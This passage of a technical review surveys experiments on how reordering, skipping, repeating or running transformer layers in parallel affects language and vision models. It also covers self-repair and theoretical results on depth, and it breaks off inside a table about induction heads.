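In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) measured how much changing the layer order harms a model. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words) a model is choosing between. Shuffling ten layers of Llama 2 7B, starting at layer 15, raised its perplexity on their sample of text from 6.2 to 9.1. Running ten layers in parallel from layer 17 and adding their outputs raised it to 9.3. In both cases, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next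 token fell from about 16% to 11%, which is a substantial loss but far from a collapse.

Disrupting the order of neighbouring layers did much less harm than disrupting the order over a long range. Calvo González and colleagues grouped layers 4 to 29 into 13 successive pairs and ran the two layers of each pair in parallel, and perplexity again rose only to 9.1. Both layers in a pair receive the same input, so neither can use the other's output, but the pairs still run in their original order. This change affects 26 of the 32 layers and does about as much damage as shuffling ten. Groups of three worked less well than pairs.

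### A shared representation but different work

Sun and colleagues argue that the middle layers tolerate skipping and swapping because they share a representation, in which a direction in the running vector means much the same thing at layer 10 as at layer 20. The vectors after different middle layers point in similar directions, while those after the first two and last two layers of Llama 2 7B differ from the rest. This similarity is weak evidence by itself, because each layer adds to the vector it receives, and a small addition leaves a vector almost unchanged. Stronger evidence is that the layers with similar vectors are also the ones that tolerate skipping and swapping.

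The middle layers share a representation, but they are not interchangeable. Replacing them with copies of the centre layer did more damage than any other change tested, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. If the middle layers all computed the same function, this replacement would have changed nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that they compute different functions.

Repeating one layer may do much more damage than skipping layers because the copies all push the running vector in the same direction. Suppose 16 different layers each add a vector of length 1, at right angles to one another. Together they move the running vector by $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If 16 copies of one layer add the same vector, they move it by 16. Later layers then receive a vector unlike any in training. When Sun and colleagues tracked the running vector, they found this kind of drift with repeated layers but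 not with skipped ones, along with a jump in variance at the last two layers.

The drift complicates their conclusion a little. The damage from repetition shows that the layers differ, but not by how much, since even a useful operation could do harm if the model applied it at full strength many times. Scaling down the copies, as Jastrzębski and colleagues did with their repeated block, would test more fairly how similar the layers are.

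### Swapping neighbours and the four stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes to more models. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, they deleted each layer in turn or swapped it with its neighbour, then compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact model. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy. A 2025 revision adds Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and leaves these figures unchanged.

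The range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in some models, though not in GPT-2. Elsewhere, swaps did less harm than deletions, as expected when both layers still contribute. But swapping neighbours is a very mild test of order, since in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL it reverses only one of the 1,128 pairs of layers.

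From this pattern and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens; the first layer is indispensable |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features of meaning | A simple classifier can best tell which sense of a word is meant from the middle layers |
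| Prediction ensembling | Turns the features into candidate next tokens | From about the midpoint, the predictions readable from the running vector become more definite |
| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates | Units that lower the probability of particular tokens become common near the end |

If a transformer computes in stages of several layers each, layer order would matter between stages but hardly within them. This account is still a layered one, although much of the evidence for it comes from experiments that people often cite against the view that networks compute layer by layer. It resembles the few levels of refinement that Greff and colleagues proposed for image networks.

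The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. Guessing on the word-sense test gives 50% accuracy, and the model stayed below 65% at every depth, so the peak in the middle layers is small. The evidence for a special first stage is much stronger, because the damage there is severe.

The swaps are weak evidence on whether the stages have to run in this order, because they never moved a layer more than one place. Sun and colleagues' shuffles are more informative. They were always centred on the middle of the network, where feature engineering is supposed to give way to ensembling, so they mixed layers from both stages. If ensembling could start only once feature engineering had finished, performance should have collapsed early. Its gradual decline suggests that the two stages overlap heavily. Lad and colleagues also describe the boundaries as approximate and accept that several stages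 may share a layer.

They also measured how a layer's output changes after a swap, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. This comes close to testing whether blocks refine each other's output or work independently. In the feature-engineering region, a feed-forward block moved one place earlier produced output more like that of the block it replaced than like its usual output. Refinement predicts this, because the previous block's correction has not yet been made when the moved block runs. In the ensembling region, feed-forward blocks largely kept their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to their neighbours' output, as expected of independent blocks. A single model may therefore contain both kinds of block, which would explain why neither the refinement nor the ensemble account fits all the data.

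### Vision transformers in arbitrary order

The strongest counterexample comes from image recognition. In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) ran all 12 layers of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, in random order. They then retrained the models with a new random order for every batch of images and tested them again. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%.

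| Model and data | Ordinary training, normal order | Ordinary training, random order | Random-order training, normal order | Random-order training, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.61 | 0.13 | 75.22 | 62.77 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.16 | 0.12 | 76.57 | 66.62 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.62 | 0.64 | 64.43 | 54.34 |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.31 | 0.53 | 75.04 | 64.99 |

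Skip connections alone therefore do not make a network robust to reordering. But this result is consistent with the experiments on language models, which kept the layers at both ends in place. When all 12 layers are shuffled at random, the first and last both keep their positions in only 1 of 132 shuffles on average. Almost every test therefore moved the first or last layer, and Sun and colleagues found such layers to be indispensable. Shuffling only the middle eight layers of the same vision transformers would show whether their middle layers are also more sensitive to order than those of Llama 2.

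Layers in the retrained models behave differently depending on their position, even though the models reach 62.77% in orders they mostly never saw in training. Each gated network of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, had to handle only one order. In one version of the retraining experiment, a small classifier attached to each layer could identify the layer's current position from its output in 99.99% of cases. Layers also tended to add less to the running vector the further they were from their original position. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a layer learns to contribute when its input looks familiar and otherwise lets the skip connection carry the vector past it.

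So part of this tolerance comes from layers that contribute less when they are out of place. A shuffled network may use only some of its 12 layers on any one run, which would help explain why it remains 12 points less accurate than the same network in normal order. Freiberger and colleagues attribute that gap to starting from models trained in the normal order. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to select a suitable layer order for each input.

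### Newer models

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, mapped the boundaries between layers more finely in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 36 layers. They either skipped each contiguous block of layers or ran it twice in a row, then measured accuracy on exam questions from six subjects. Running a block twice also tests order, because the block's first layer then receives the output of its last.

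Accuracy collapsed when the model skipped or repeated a block of layers that spanned layer 6, but skipping layers after layer 25 did little harm. The similarities between the next-token predictions read off after each layer also changed at these two depths. These boundaries divide the model into a beginning, a middle and an end, similar to the division Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2. Westerhoff and colleagues caution that their map of these stages is correlational and covers one model and one benchmark.

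Repeating layers 18 to 22 even raised accuracy. A model with 36 layers has 666 contiguous blocks, so the best of them would probably have shown some gain by chance. But other studies also found benefits from repeating layers. Lad and colleagues found that repeating blocks late in a model made its predictions more definite and improved some benchmark scores. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports gains from repeating layers of unmodified models, such as 1.3 points on the exam benchmark MMLU for a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, without making word prediction worse. These findings are compatible with the disastrous result of repeating Llama 2's centre layer, because in these experiments all the other layers still ran.

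Repeating layers can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. Westerhoff and colleagues also re-examined a method by Li and colleagues that searches for a helpful combination of skipped and repeated layers for each question. Such combinations often exist, but when one had fixed a wrong answer, undoing a single change in it usually brought the error back. Li and colleagues had trained a small network to predict good combinations. It raised accuracy in the original set-up, but only because the rearranged model gave its answers in the required format more often.

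Layer order also matters in TabPFN-3, a transformer that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new ones, using 24 layers for this task. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that rearranging these layers without retraining made the predictions worse on average, as did replacing them with repeats of a single layer. Yet on 72 tasks, a classifier fitted to the output of layer 2 scored 82.2%, compared with 85.6% for one fitted to the output of the last layer. A network's final accuracy can therefore depend on layer order even when most labels can be predicted from an early layer's output.

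The language models in these reordering tests have eight billion weights or fewer, far below the size of today's leading systems. Sun and colleagues also tested layer skipping in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, and the damage depended on the fraction of layers skipped in much the same way at each size. Models of similar size can also differ. Mistral 7B behaved like Llama 2, but Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering.

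### Which layers and which tasks tolerate reordering?

The first layer has to come first in every language model that Lad and colleagues tested. The next few layers are also sensitive to order, up to about layer 4 in Llama 2 7B and layer 6 in Qwen3-8B, as are the last one or two layers in many models. Neighbouring layers between these can usually be swapped or run in parallel with a modest loss in performance. Shuffling longer runs of layers reduces performance more, and the best documented tolerance for it is in the second half of Llama 2, from about layer 15 to layer 25.

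How much a disturbance affects performance also depends on the task. In Sun and colleagues' tests, performance fell most steeply on GSM8K and ARC under most of the variants, and less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They infer that step-by-step reasoning depends more on layer order than judging what sounds plausible does.

In one of their examples, Llama 2 had to work out the cost of three sets of clothes with a few of its middle layers running in parallel. It correctly set out to multiply the price of each item by three, but got the products wrong. For three pairs of shorts at \$16.50 it gave \$50.50 instead of \$49.50, and for three pairs of shoes at \$42 it gave \$142 instead of \$126. This is only one case, but it suggests that the model could still plan the calculation but failed at the arithmetic.

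GSM8K also requires the model to write out a whole solution, so small errors can accumulate. If a damaged model agreed with the original on 95% of tokens, independently at each step, it would reproduce a 100-token solution less than 1% of the time. Many of the changed tokens would be harmless, but one wrong digit can make the answer wrong. Accumulated errors cannot explain the losses on ARC, where the model only has to pick one of a few answers, but ARC tests knowledge of science as well as reasoning.

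The table uses results from Calvo González and colleagues to compare tasks in which the model only picks an answer. It converts their accuracies to Sun and colleagues' scale, where 100% is the intact model's accuracy and 0% is the accuracy of guessing. Each column corresponds to a different number of neighbouring pairs of layers run in parallel.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B, 7 pairs | Llama 2 7B, 9 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 5 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 8 pairs |
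|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 95% | 94% | 92% | 81% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 97% | 91% | 95% | 77% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 97% | 80% | 96% | 55% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 91% | 74% | 94% | 49% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 98% | 49% | 96% | 20% |

Llama 2's MMLU score barely changes when seven pairs of layers run in parallel, but running two more pairs (layers 10 to 13) in parallel halves it. If the model were generally sensitive to layer order, the score would have fallen earlier. The abrupt drop looks more like the loss of a particular operation that needs those layers in sequence.

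That operation may be matching an answer to its letter rather than reasoning. MMLU usually requires the model to name the letter of the right option, whereas PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC compare the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. A model that could still pick out the right answer but could no longer match it to its letter would fail only on MMLU. Running the same layers in parallel and scoring MMLU by the text of the answers would show how much of the loss comes from the format.

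Fine-tuning can recover some of the lost accuracy. Calvo González and colleagues took six pairs of layers in Llama 3.2 3B and ran the two layers in each pair in parallel, which left 71% of the model's MMLU score on the same scale. They then fine-tuned only those layers, and after about 8,000 steps the score rose to 90%. The weights had depended on the layer order used in training, but the layers could relearn most of what they did in a shallower arrangement.

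## Why do different tests of layer order disagree?

Llama 2 still works passably when its middle layers run in reverse order, but it fails when copies of a single layer replace them. Much of the apparent conflict arises because reversal changes only the order of the layers, while replacement removes layers. Swapping two layers can do little harm even when the model needs both of them, or when one depends on the other.

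### What each intervention tests

Take two neighbouring residual blocks, one that adds $f$ and then one that adds $g$. An input $x$ becomes

$$x + f(x) + g\big(x + f(x)\big)$$

The table gives the result after each of four common interventions and the main term by which it differs from the original. Here $g'f$ is the shift in $g$'s output from adding $f$'s update to $g$'s input, where $g'$ is the matrix of $g$'s derivatives.

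| Intervention | Result | Main difference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete $g$ | $x + f(x)$ | $g$ | What does the block add? |
| Replace $g$ by a copy of $f$ | $x + f(x) + f(x + f(x))$ | $g - f$ | Can one block substitute for the other? |
| Run both in parallel | $x + f(x) + g(x)$ | $g'f$ | Does $g$ use what $f$ added? |
| Swap them | $x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$ | $g'f - f'g$ | Do the blocks commute? |

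Retraining a network after any of these changes tests whether it can adapt, which is a weaker requirement than working without retraining. For example, Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, deleted layers from Qwen3-8B and then briefly fine-tuned a small set of added weights, which reversed 48 to 60% of the rise in perplexity caused by the deletions.

Garcia also tried averaging the weights of two layers, which fails even when the layers compute similar functions. Merging layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2-Medium this way raised perplexity by 677%, whereas deleting layer 5 raised it by 5%. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with their units arranged differently, in which case averaging combines unrelated weights.

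### Why swaps can be cheap

If $f$'s update is small, $g(x + f(x))$ is approximately $g(x) + g'f$. The original order therefore gives $x + f + g + g'f$, and the reverse order gives $x + f + g + f'g$. Both contain $f$ and $g$, so swapping the blocks changes the result only by the difference between $g'f$ and $f'g$. If the blocks' outputs and derivatives are all proportional to a small number $\varepsilon$, deleting a block changes the result by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, and swapping two blocks changes it by order $\varepsilon^2$.

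A linear example makes the difference concrete. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and let one block add $0.1Ax$ and the next add $0.1Bx$. The first block adds a tenth of the second number to the first number, and the second block does the reverse. Each block's input is thus exactly the number that the other block changes, so the two are as far from independent as two such blocks can be.

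| Intervention | Resulting map | Largest change to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.1&1.01\end{pmatrix}$ | – |
| Run both in parallel | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.01 |
| Swap them | $\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.1\\0.1&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.01 |
| Delete the $B$ block | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.1 |
| Replace the $B$ block by a copy of the $A$ block | $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.1 |

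The swap only moves 0.01 from one diagonal entry to the other, while the deletion removes an entry of 0.1. If the factor 0.1 were 1, both would change an entry by 1. The blocks depend on each other in the same way with either factor, and only the size of their updates differs. A network can therefore tolerate swaps just because its blocks make small updates, even if its paths are not independent.

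Measuring the damage by the change in the model's predictions exaggerates the contrast, because the usual measures of divergence between two sets of probabilities grow roughly with the square of a small disturbance. A disturbance a tenth as large produces a divergence about a hundredth as large.

Park uses the same argument for the 48-block puzzle, putting the error from a swap at about the product of the two updates' sizes.

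Blocks that commute can still depend on each other. In the earlier toy example of refinement, each block adds half the remaining difference between an estimate and its target of 1. The blocks are identical, so swapping them changes nothing. But starting from 0, two blocks bring the estimate to 0.75 when run in sequence and to 1 when run in parallel, because in parallel the second block's input doesn't include what the first added.

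Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, prove the general version of both formulas, for swapping and for running in parallel, and point out that neither error determines the other. They apply this to the attention and feed-forward blocks inside a single transformer layer. For each of the 36 layers of GPT-2-large, they measured how much the feed-forward block's output changes if its input lacks the attention block's update. They then ran the two blocks in parallel in some of the layers. Doing so in the 18 layers with the smallest changes raised perplexity by about 2%, but doing so in just four of the layers with the largest changes raised it by about 34%. The feed-forward block therefore depends on the attention block much more in some layers than in others.

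The small-update argument probably fits very deep residual image networks better than transformers. Garcia estimated the most that each layer's update can magnify a small change in its input. The factor was between 0.75 and 1.8 for all but the first and last layers of GPT-2-Medium, and it rose to about 12 in the last layer of Pythia-410M. With factors this large, the second-order term need not be small, so if swapping two layers still does little harm, there must be another reason. The layers may be so alike that $g'f$ and $f'g$ nearly cancel, or each layer's actual update may lie mostly outside the directions to which the other layer is most sensitive.

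### Replacement and interchange

Garcia's main experiment compares two tests that researchers had often treated as one. In *replacement*, a copy of layer $j$ takes the place of layer $i$, and the original layer $j$ stays where it is. In *interchange*, the two layers trade places. Both tests measure the damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact model $M$ and those of the altered one, averaged over a set of prompts:

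$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j) = \max\big(\text{KL}(M \,\|\, M_{i \leftarrow j}),\; \text{KL}(M \,\|\, M_{j \leftarrow i})\big)$$

$$d_{\text{inter}}(i,j) = \text{KL}(M \,\|\, M_{i \leftrightarrow j})$$

A divergence of 0 means identical predictions. At 0.05, the altered model typically gives 5% less probability to the tokens the intact model would produce, and at 2 it gives 86% less.

Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. The distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs, and below 0.05 for 18 of those. The closest pair was layers 4 and 5, counting from 0, at 0.036, and most of the other close pairs lay between layers 4 and 8. Every pair that included the first or last layer was above 2.0. The paper also reports that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs were below 0.10, including the last two layers, which contradicts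 the previous figure. Interchange gave similar distances for neighbouring layers in this model, so the choice of test made little difference for them.

Garcia used each test to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, then measured how much perplexity rose on the same text. The choice of test mattered a great deal in Qwen3-8B. The random row shows a single random choice of layers for each model.

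| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest replacement distance | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest interchange distance | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| One layer deleted, chosen by replacement | +11.2% | +9.2% |
| One layer deleted, chosen by interchange | +2.5% | +9.2% |
| Three layers deleted, chosen by replacement | +48.1% | +39.1% |
| Three layers deleted, chosen by interchange | +10.2% | +40.3% |
| Three layers deleted at random | +17.2% | +40.4% |

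In Qwen3-8B, interchange picked much better layers to delete than replacement, which did worse than random choice. Interchange's result was 10.2% in a version that chose layers close together and 15.3% in one that spread them out, which was still far better than replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B the two tests tied. Both beat random choice when one layer was deleted (9.2% against 20.2%) and when five were (about 85% against 142%), but not when three were.

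Llama's layers are far easier to swap or replace than Qwen's, but even the least harmful single deletion does almost four times as much damage in Llama. The two models' prompts differed in number and length, so the distances are only roughly comparable, but that probably can't account for a thirtyfold gap. Llama's pattern is what one would expect if neighbouring layers make similar updates and all of those updates are necessary. One layer could then replace another, but deleting a layer would remove its contribution.

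Garcia also measured the gap between the two distances during training, averaged over neighbouring layers. In Pythia-410M, it grew from 0.035 in the untrained network to 0.263 at the end of training. In Pythia-1.4B, it grew from 0.034 to 0.403, though not steadily. Garcia's explanation is that layers specialise during training, becoming hard to duplicate, but can still be swapped with a neighbour without much harm.

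The growth in the gap is real, but it is weaker evidence for specialisation than it appears. An untrained network's predictions are nearly random, so neither replacing nor interchanging its layers can do much harm. If both distances then grow in proportion, the difference between them grows too, but their ratio does not. In 24-layer models that Garcia trained from scratch, the average ratio moved the other way, with interchange distance rising from 38–46% of replacement distance after 5,000 steps to 68–82% after 30,000. Those averages include distant pairs of layers, so they do not directly contradict the Pythia result. The gap also varies widely between pairs, which the average does not show. At the end of training, the larger Pythia model had a lower median gap than the smaller one (0.067 against 0.148), but its largest gap was 2.36.

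The distance between layers also affects which test does more damage. In two of Garcia's small models, each with 16 layers, interchange did less damage than replacement for neighbours, but typically 16 to 44% more for layers three or four places apart. These results contradict the paper's statement that interchange never did more damage than replacement in any pair tested. They fit the derivation above, because swapping neighbours reverses the order of one pair of layers, while swapping layers four places apart reverses seven pairs, and each reversal adds its own second-order error.

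### Larger updates or more sensitive layers?

Deletion results are also ambiguous, because the change in output depends on both the size of the missing update and how strongly the rest of the network responds to a disturbance of that size. If deleting a block becomes more harmful during training, its update may have grown, the rest of the network may have become more sensitive, or both. Only the change in sensitivity concerns how later layers treat earlier results.

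In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) measured the two separately. They bypassed each of the ten inner blocks (whole transformer layers) of Pythia-160M, early and late in training, in six runs with different random seeds. They also measured the size of the update that each bypass removed, relative to the running vector.

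To isolate the response, they then applied disturbances of equal size at both stages. For each block and token, they based this size on the smaller of the early and late updates. They moved the running vector by 25, 50, 75 or 100% of that update's size, in the direction the bypass would have moved it, and recorded how much the predictions changed. The table gives the results for Pythia and for a single training run of the larger OLMo-2 7B, measured in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

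| | Pythia-160M, early | Pythia-160M, late | OLMo-2 7B, early | OLMo-2 7B, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top predictions changed by bypass | 28.99% | 36.91% | 14.57% | 13.11% |
| Divergence after bypass | 0.0723 | 0.1216 | 0.0233 | 0.0180 |
| Relative size of missing update | 0.395 | 0.593 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Divergence after matched disturbance | 0.0290 | 0.0264 | 0.0064 | 0.0062 |

In Pythia, bypassing a block changes more predictions late in training because each block adds more, even though the network responds slightly less to a disturbance of a given size. A rough calculation supports this. The update grew by a factor of 1.5, which by the square rule would raise the divergence by a factor of about 2.3. The divergence rose by a factor of only 1.7, so something must have offset part of the growth. Someone who only deleted blocks could easily have concluded that later layers had come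 to rely more heavily on earlier ones.

The matched response fell during training when averaged over disturbances of different sizes. But the response to the smallest disturbances rose while the response to the two largest fell, so describing a network's sensitivity with one number is misleading.

In OLMo, by contrast, the updates stayed the same size and the matched response fell by only 3%, but the divergence after a bypass fell by 23%. Neither average explains that drop, which may depend on where in the text, or in which blocks, the large updates occur. The relative size of the updates also matters for the swap argument, because an update 40 to 60% as large as the running vector is not small.

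### Self-repair

Deleting a block also changes what later blocks do. In the two-block example, deleting $f$ removes both $f$ and the shift $g'f$ that it causes in $g$. If that shift opposes $f$, the network loses less than $f$ contributed. Researchers call this self-repair.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when a whole attention layer was deleted, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to make it more robust to damage. Most deletions affected only a few later layers.

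Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads, which work side by side within an attention block. They first measured a head's direct effect, which is how much its output alone adds to the score of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with the head's output on an unrelated text and measured how far the score fell. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the network has repaired 0.3.

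They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually partial, and it varied so much from token to token that the score sometimes rose after the deletion. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain it.

Some self-repair happens without any reaction by later layers. Before a transformer computes its scores, it divides the running vector by a measure of that vector's length. Removing a head's output usually makes the vector shorter, so everything left in it gets scaled up. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the scaling rises by 2%. The score becomes $14.5 \times 1.02 = 14.79$, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

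A newer explanation is that the remaining compensation is already at work before anyone deletes anything. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal outright, they turned it down in steps, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to the strength it has for the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict. The contribution followed a straight line:

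$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of those 68, so they counteract the signal in the intact model. Suppose a signal adds 1 to the correct answer and a later component subtracts 0.4 times the signal. Deleting the signal also removes the subtraction, so the answer loses 0.6 instead of 1. This looks like a repair of 0.4, but the later component has followed the same rule throughout.

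Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, which should not happen if a component switched on only after damage. The rule is less certain beyond this task. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, and the line flattens once the signal exceeds its natural range. However, they found the same pattern in seven of ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name.

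Compensation also seems specific to what is missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed a set of three heads whose backups were known, then removed other sets of three that did as much damage. The backups stood out clearly only after the first set was removed, with a detection score of about 0.94, compared with 0.40 for the other sets (chance is 0.5).

Tao and colleagues tested whole blocks for targeted compensation and found none. Late in training, the disturbance from a missing update faded slightly more on its way to the output than disturbances in random directions, but slightly less than disturbances from missing updates taken from other positions in the text. These results are compatible with those of Ahmad and colleagues, because individual neurons can oppose a signal even if the rest of the network, on balance, does not.

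Self-repair affects tests of layer order as well as deletion tests. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated or swapped layers in transformers that make predictions from tables, and read off a prediction after every layer. Accuracy often dropped right after the altered layer and recovered in later layers, though in one model, TabPFN-2.5, it typically did not recover from changes to early layers. A test that measures only the final output can therefore miss a disturbance that later layers have corrected.

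Neighbouring layers correct each other even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running vector in seven families of language models. In five of the families, each layer tended to add a vector pointing partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second undoes about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not oppose each other this way, and the pattern was absent early in training.

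They then scaled the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input up or down. Scaling it up increased the opposition almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added a vector that pointed partly in the missing direction. This is direct evidence that a layer responds to what the previous layer computed.

Their main test model was Llama 3.1 8B, in which Garcia found an interchange distance below 0.10 for all 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. This is surprising for the pair that includes the first layer, since moving that layer was catastrophic in every model Lad and colleagues tested. So neighbouring layers in this model can be swapped with little effect, although each layer responds to the one before it. Swapping measures only the difference between $g'f$ and $f'g$, so it can miss a dependence that runs both ways.

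## Which computations need layers in a particular order?

Reordering experiments measure how much a new layer order harms a network's performance, but they don't identify what the network was computing. Another approach is to start from a computation with distinct steps and check whether a network carries them out in successive layers. Theoretical work has identified functions that deep networks can compute with vastly fewer units than shallow ones. Researchers have also traced step-by-step mechanisms in a few trained transformers, though other measurements suggest that language models do much less of their computation in sequence than their depth would allow.

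### What repeated composition makes cheap

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, built a well-known example from the triangle map. This function rises from 0 to 1 as its input $z$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at $z = 1$. On this interval, two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

$$f(z) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(z) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12)$$

Applying $f$ to its own output gives a function with two peaks and four straight pieces. As $z$ goes from 0 to ½, $f(z)$ rises from 0 to 1, so $f(f(z))$ rises and falls once. As $z$ goes from ½ to 1, $f(z)$ falls from 1 back to 0, so $f(f(z))$ rises and falls again. A third application doubles these counts to four peaks and eight pieces. An input of 0.3, for example, becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4.

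Each application takes one more layer of two units. A network with a single hidden layer can only add up its units' outputs, and each ReLU bends the total at one point. It needs one unit for each of the seven corners between the eight pieces and another to set the initial slope.

| Times applied | Straight pieces | Units needed, two per layer | Units needed in a single hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
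| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 1,048,576 |

Telgarsky's theorem is more general, because the shallow network can have several layers and need only approximate the function roughly. For every whole number $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units whose function differs by at least 1/64 on average from that of any network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units. With $k = 20$, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and a 20-layer network with a million units still has an average error of at least 1/64. This happens because composing functions multiplies the number of pieces, as the table shows, while adding functions only sums them.

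The example needs depth but no particular layer order. Each layer depends on the result of the one before, but all the layers compute the same map, like the identical refining blocks in the earlier toy example, so swapping two of them changes nothing. Order starts to matter when the layers compute different things. Suppose one layer applies the triangle map $f$ and another halves its input. Halving first gives $f(z/2) = z$, a straight line, while halving last gives a triangle half as high.

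The triangle map also shows a limit of linear gates. In a deep linearly gated network with one input number, each gate switches at a single point, however deep it is. Six gates can therefore produce at most seven pieces, while an ordinary ReLU network produces eight here with the same number. With 40 gates, the limit is 41 pieces, while the ReLU network produces more than a million. Functions of this kind require either a huge number of gates or a gating network whose later gates depend on earlier ones.

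None of this shows that training finds such functions. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard algorithms cannot learn a version of Telgarsky's function, even when they train deep networks that could represent it. Telgarsky also proved that deep networks of this size can fit only a small share of all possible labellings. For a large enough set of randomly labelled points, even the best weights will almost certainly misclassify at least a quarter. Lorik and colleagues complain that supporters of the hierarchical view have proofs about representation and none about learning, which is a fair criticism of this theorem. To find out what training produces, one has to look inside trained networks.

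### Paths in a two-layer transformer

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) examined very small language models that contain only attention blocks. Each attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from that position and every earlier one, and copies more information from the positions whose keys match the query better.

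If one records how much each head copies from where and holds those proportions fixed, a head becomes a linear operation. Let $H_h$ be the operation of head $h$, $W_E$ the matrix that turns tokens into vectors, and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final vectors into scores for the next token. A two-layer model then computes

$$W_U\Big(I + \sum_{h_2} H_{h_2}\Big)\Big(I + \sum_{h_1} H_{h_1}\Big) W_E\, x$$

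where $h_1$ runs over the heads of the first layer and $h_2$ over those of the second. Multiplying out gives one term for each path: a direct path that skips both layers, a path through each single head, and a path through each pair of heads. With 12 heads per layer, there are $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ paths.

This is the counterpart of the path sum for ReLU networks, and it has the same limitation. The proportions correspond to the gates, and in the second layer they depend on what the first layer wrote. A first-layer head can influence a second-layer head in two ways. It can change what the second head copies, which appears in the sum as a path through both heads. It can also change the second head's queries or keys, and therefore where that head copies from. The sum has no term for this second influence because it holds the proportions fixed.

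The induction head, the main mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found, works in this second way. It continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "blue seven lamp" and then "blue" again. A head in the first layer copies the identity of each token to the next position. In the second layer, the induction head at the last "blue" has a query that matches any position preceded by "blue".

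| Position | Token | Preceding token, copied by the first-layer head | Does it match the query "blue"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | – | no |
| 2 | seven | blue | yes |
| 3 | lamp | seven | no |
| 4 | blue | lamp | no |

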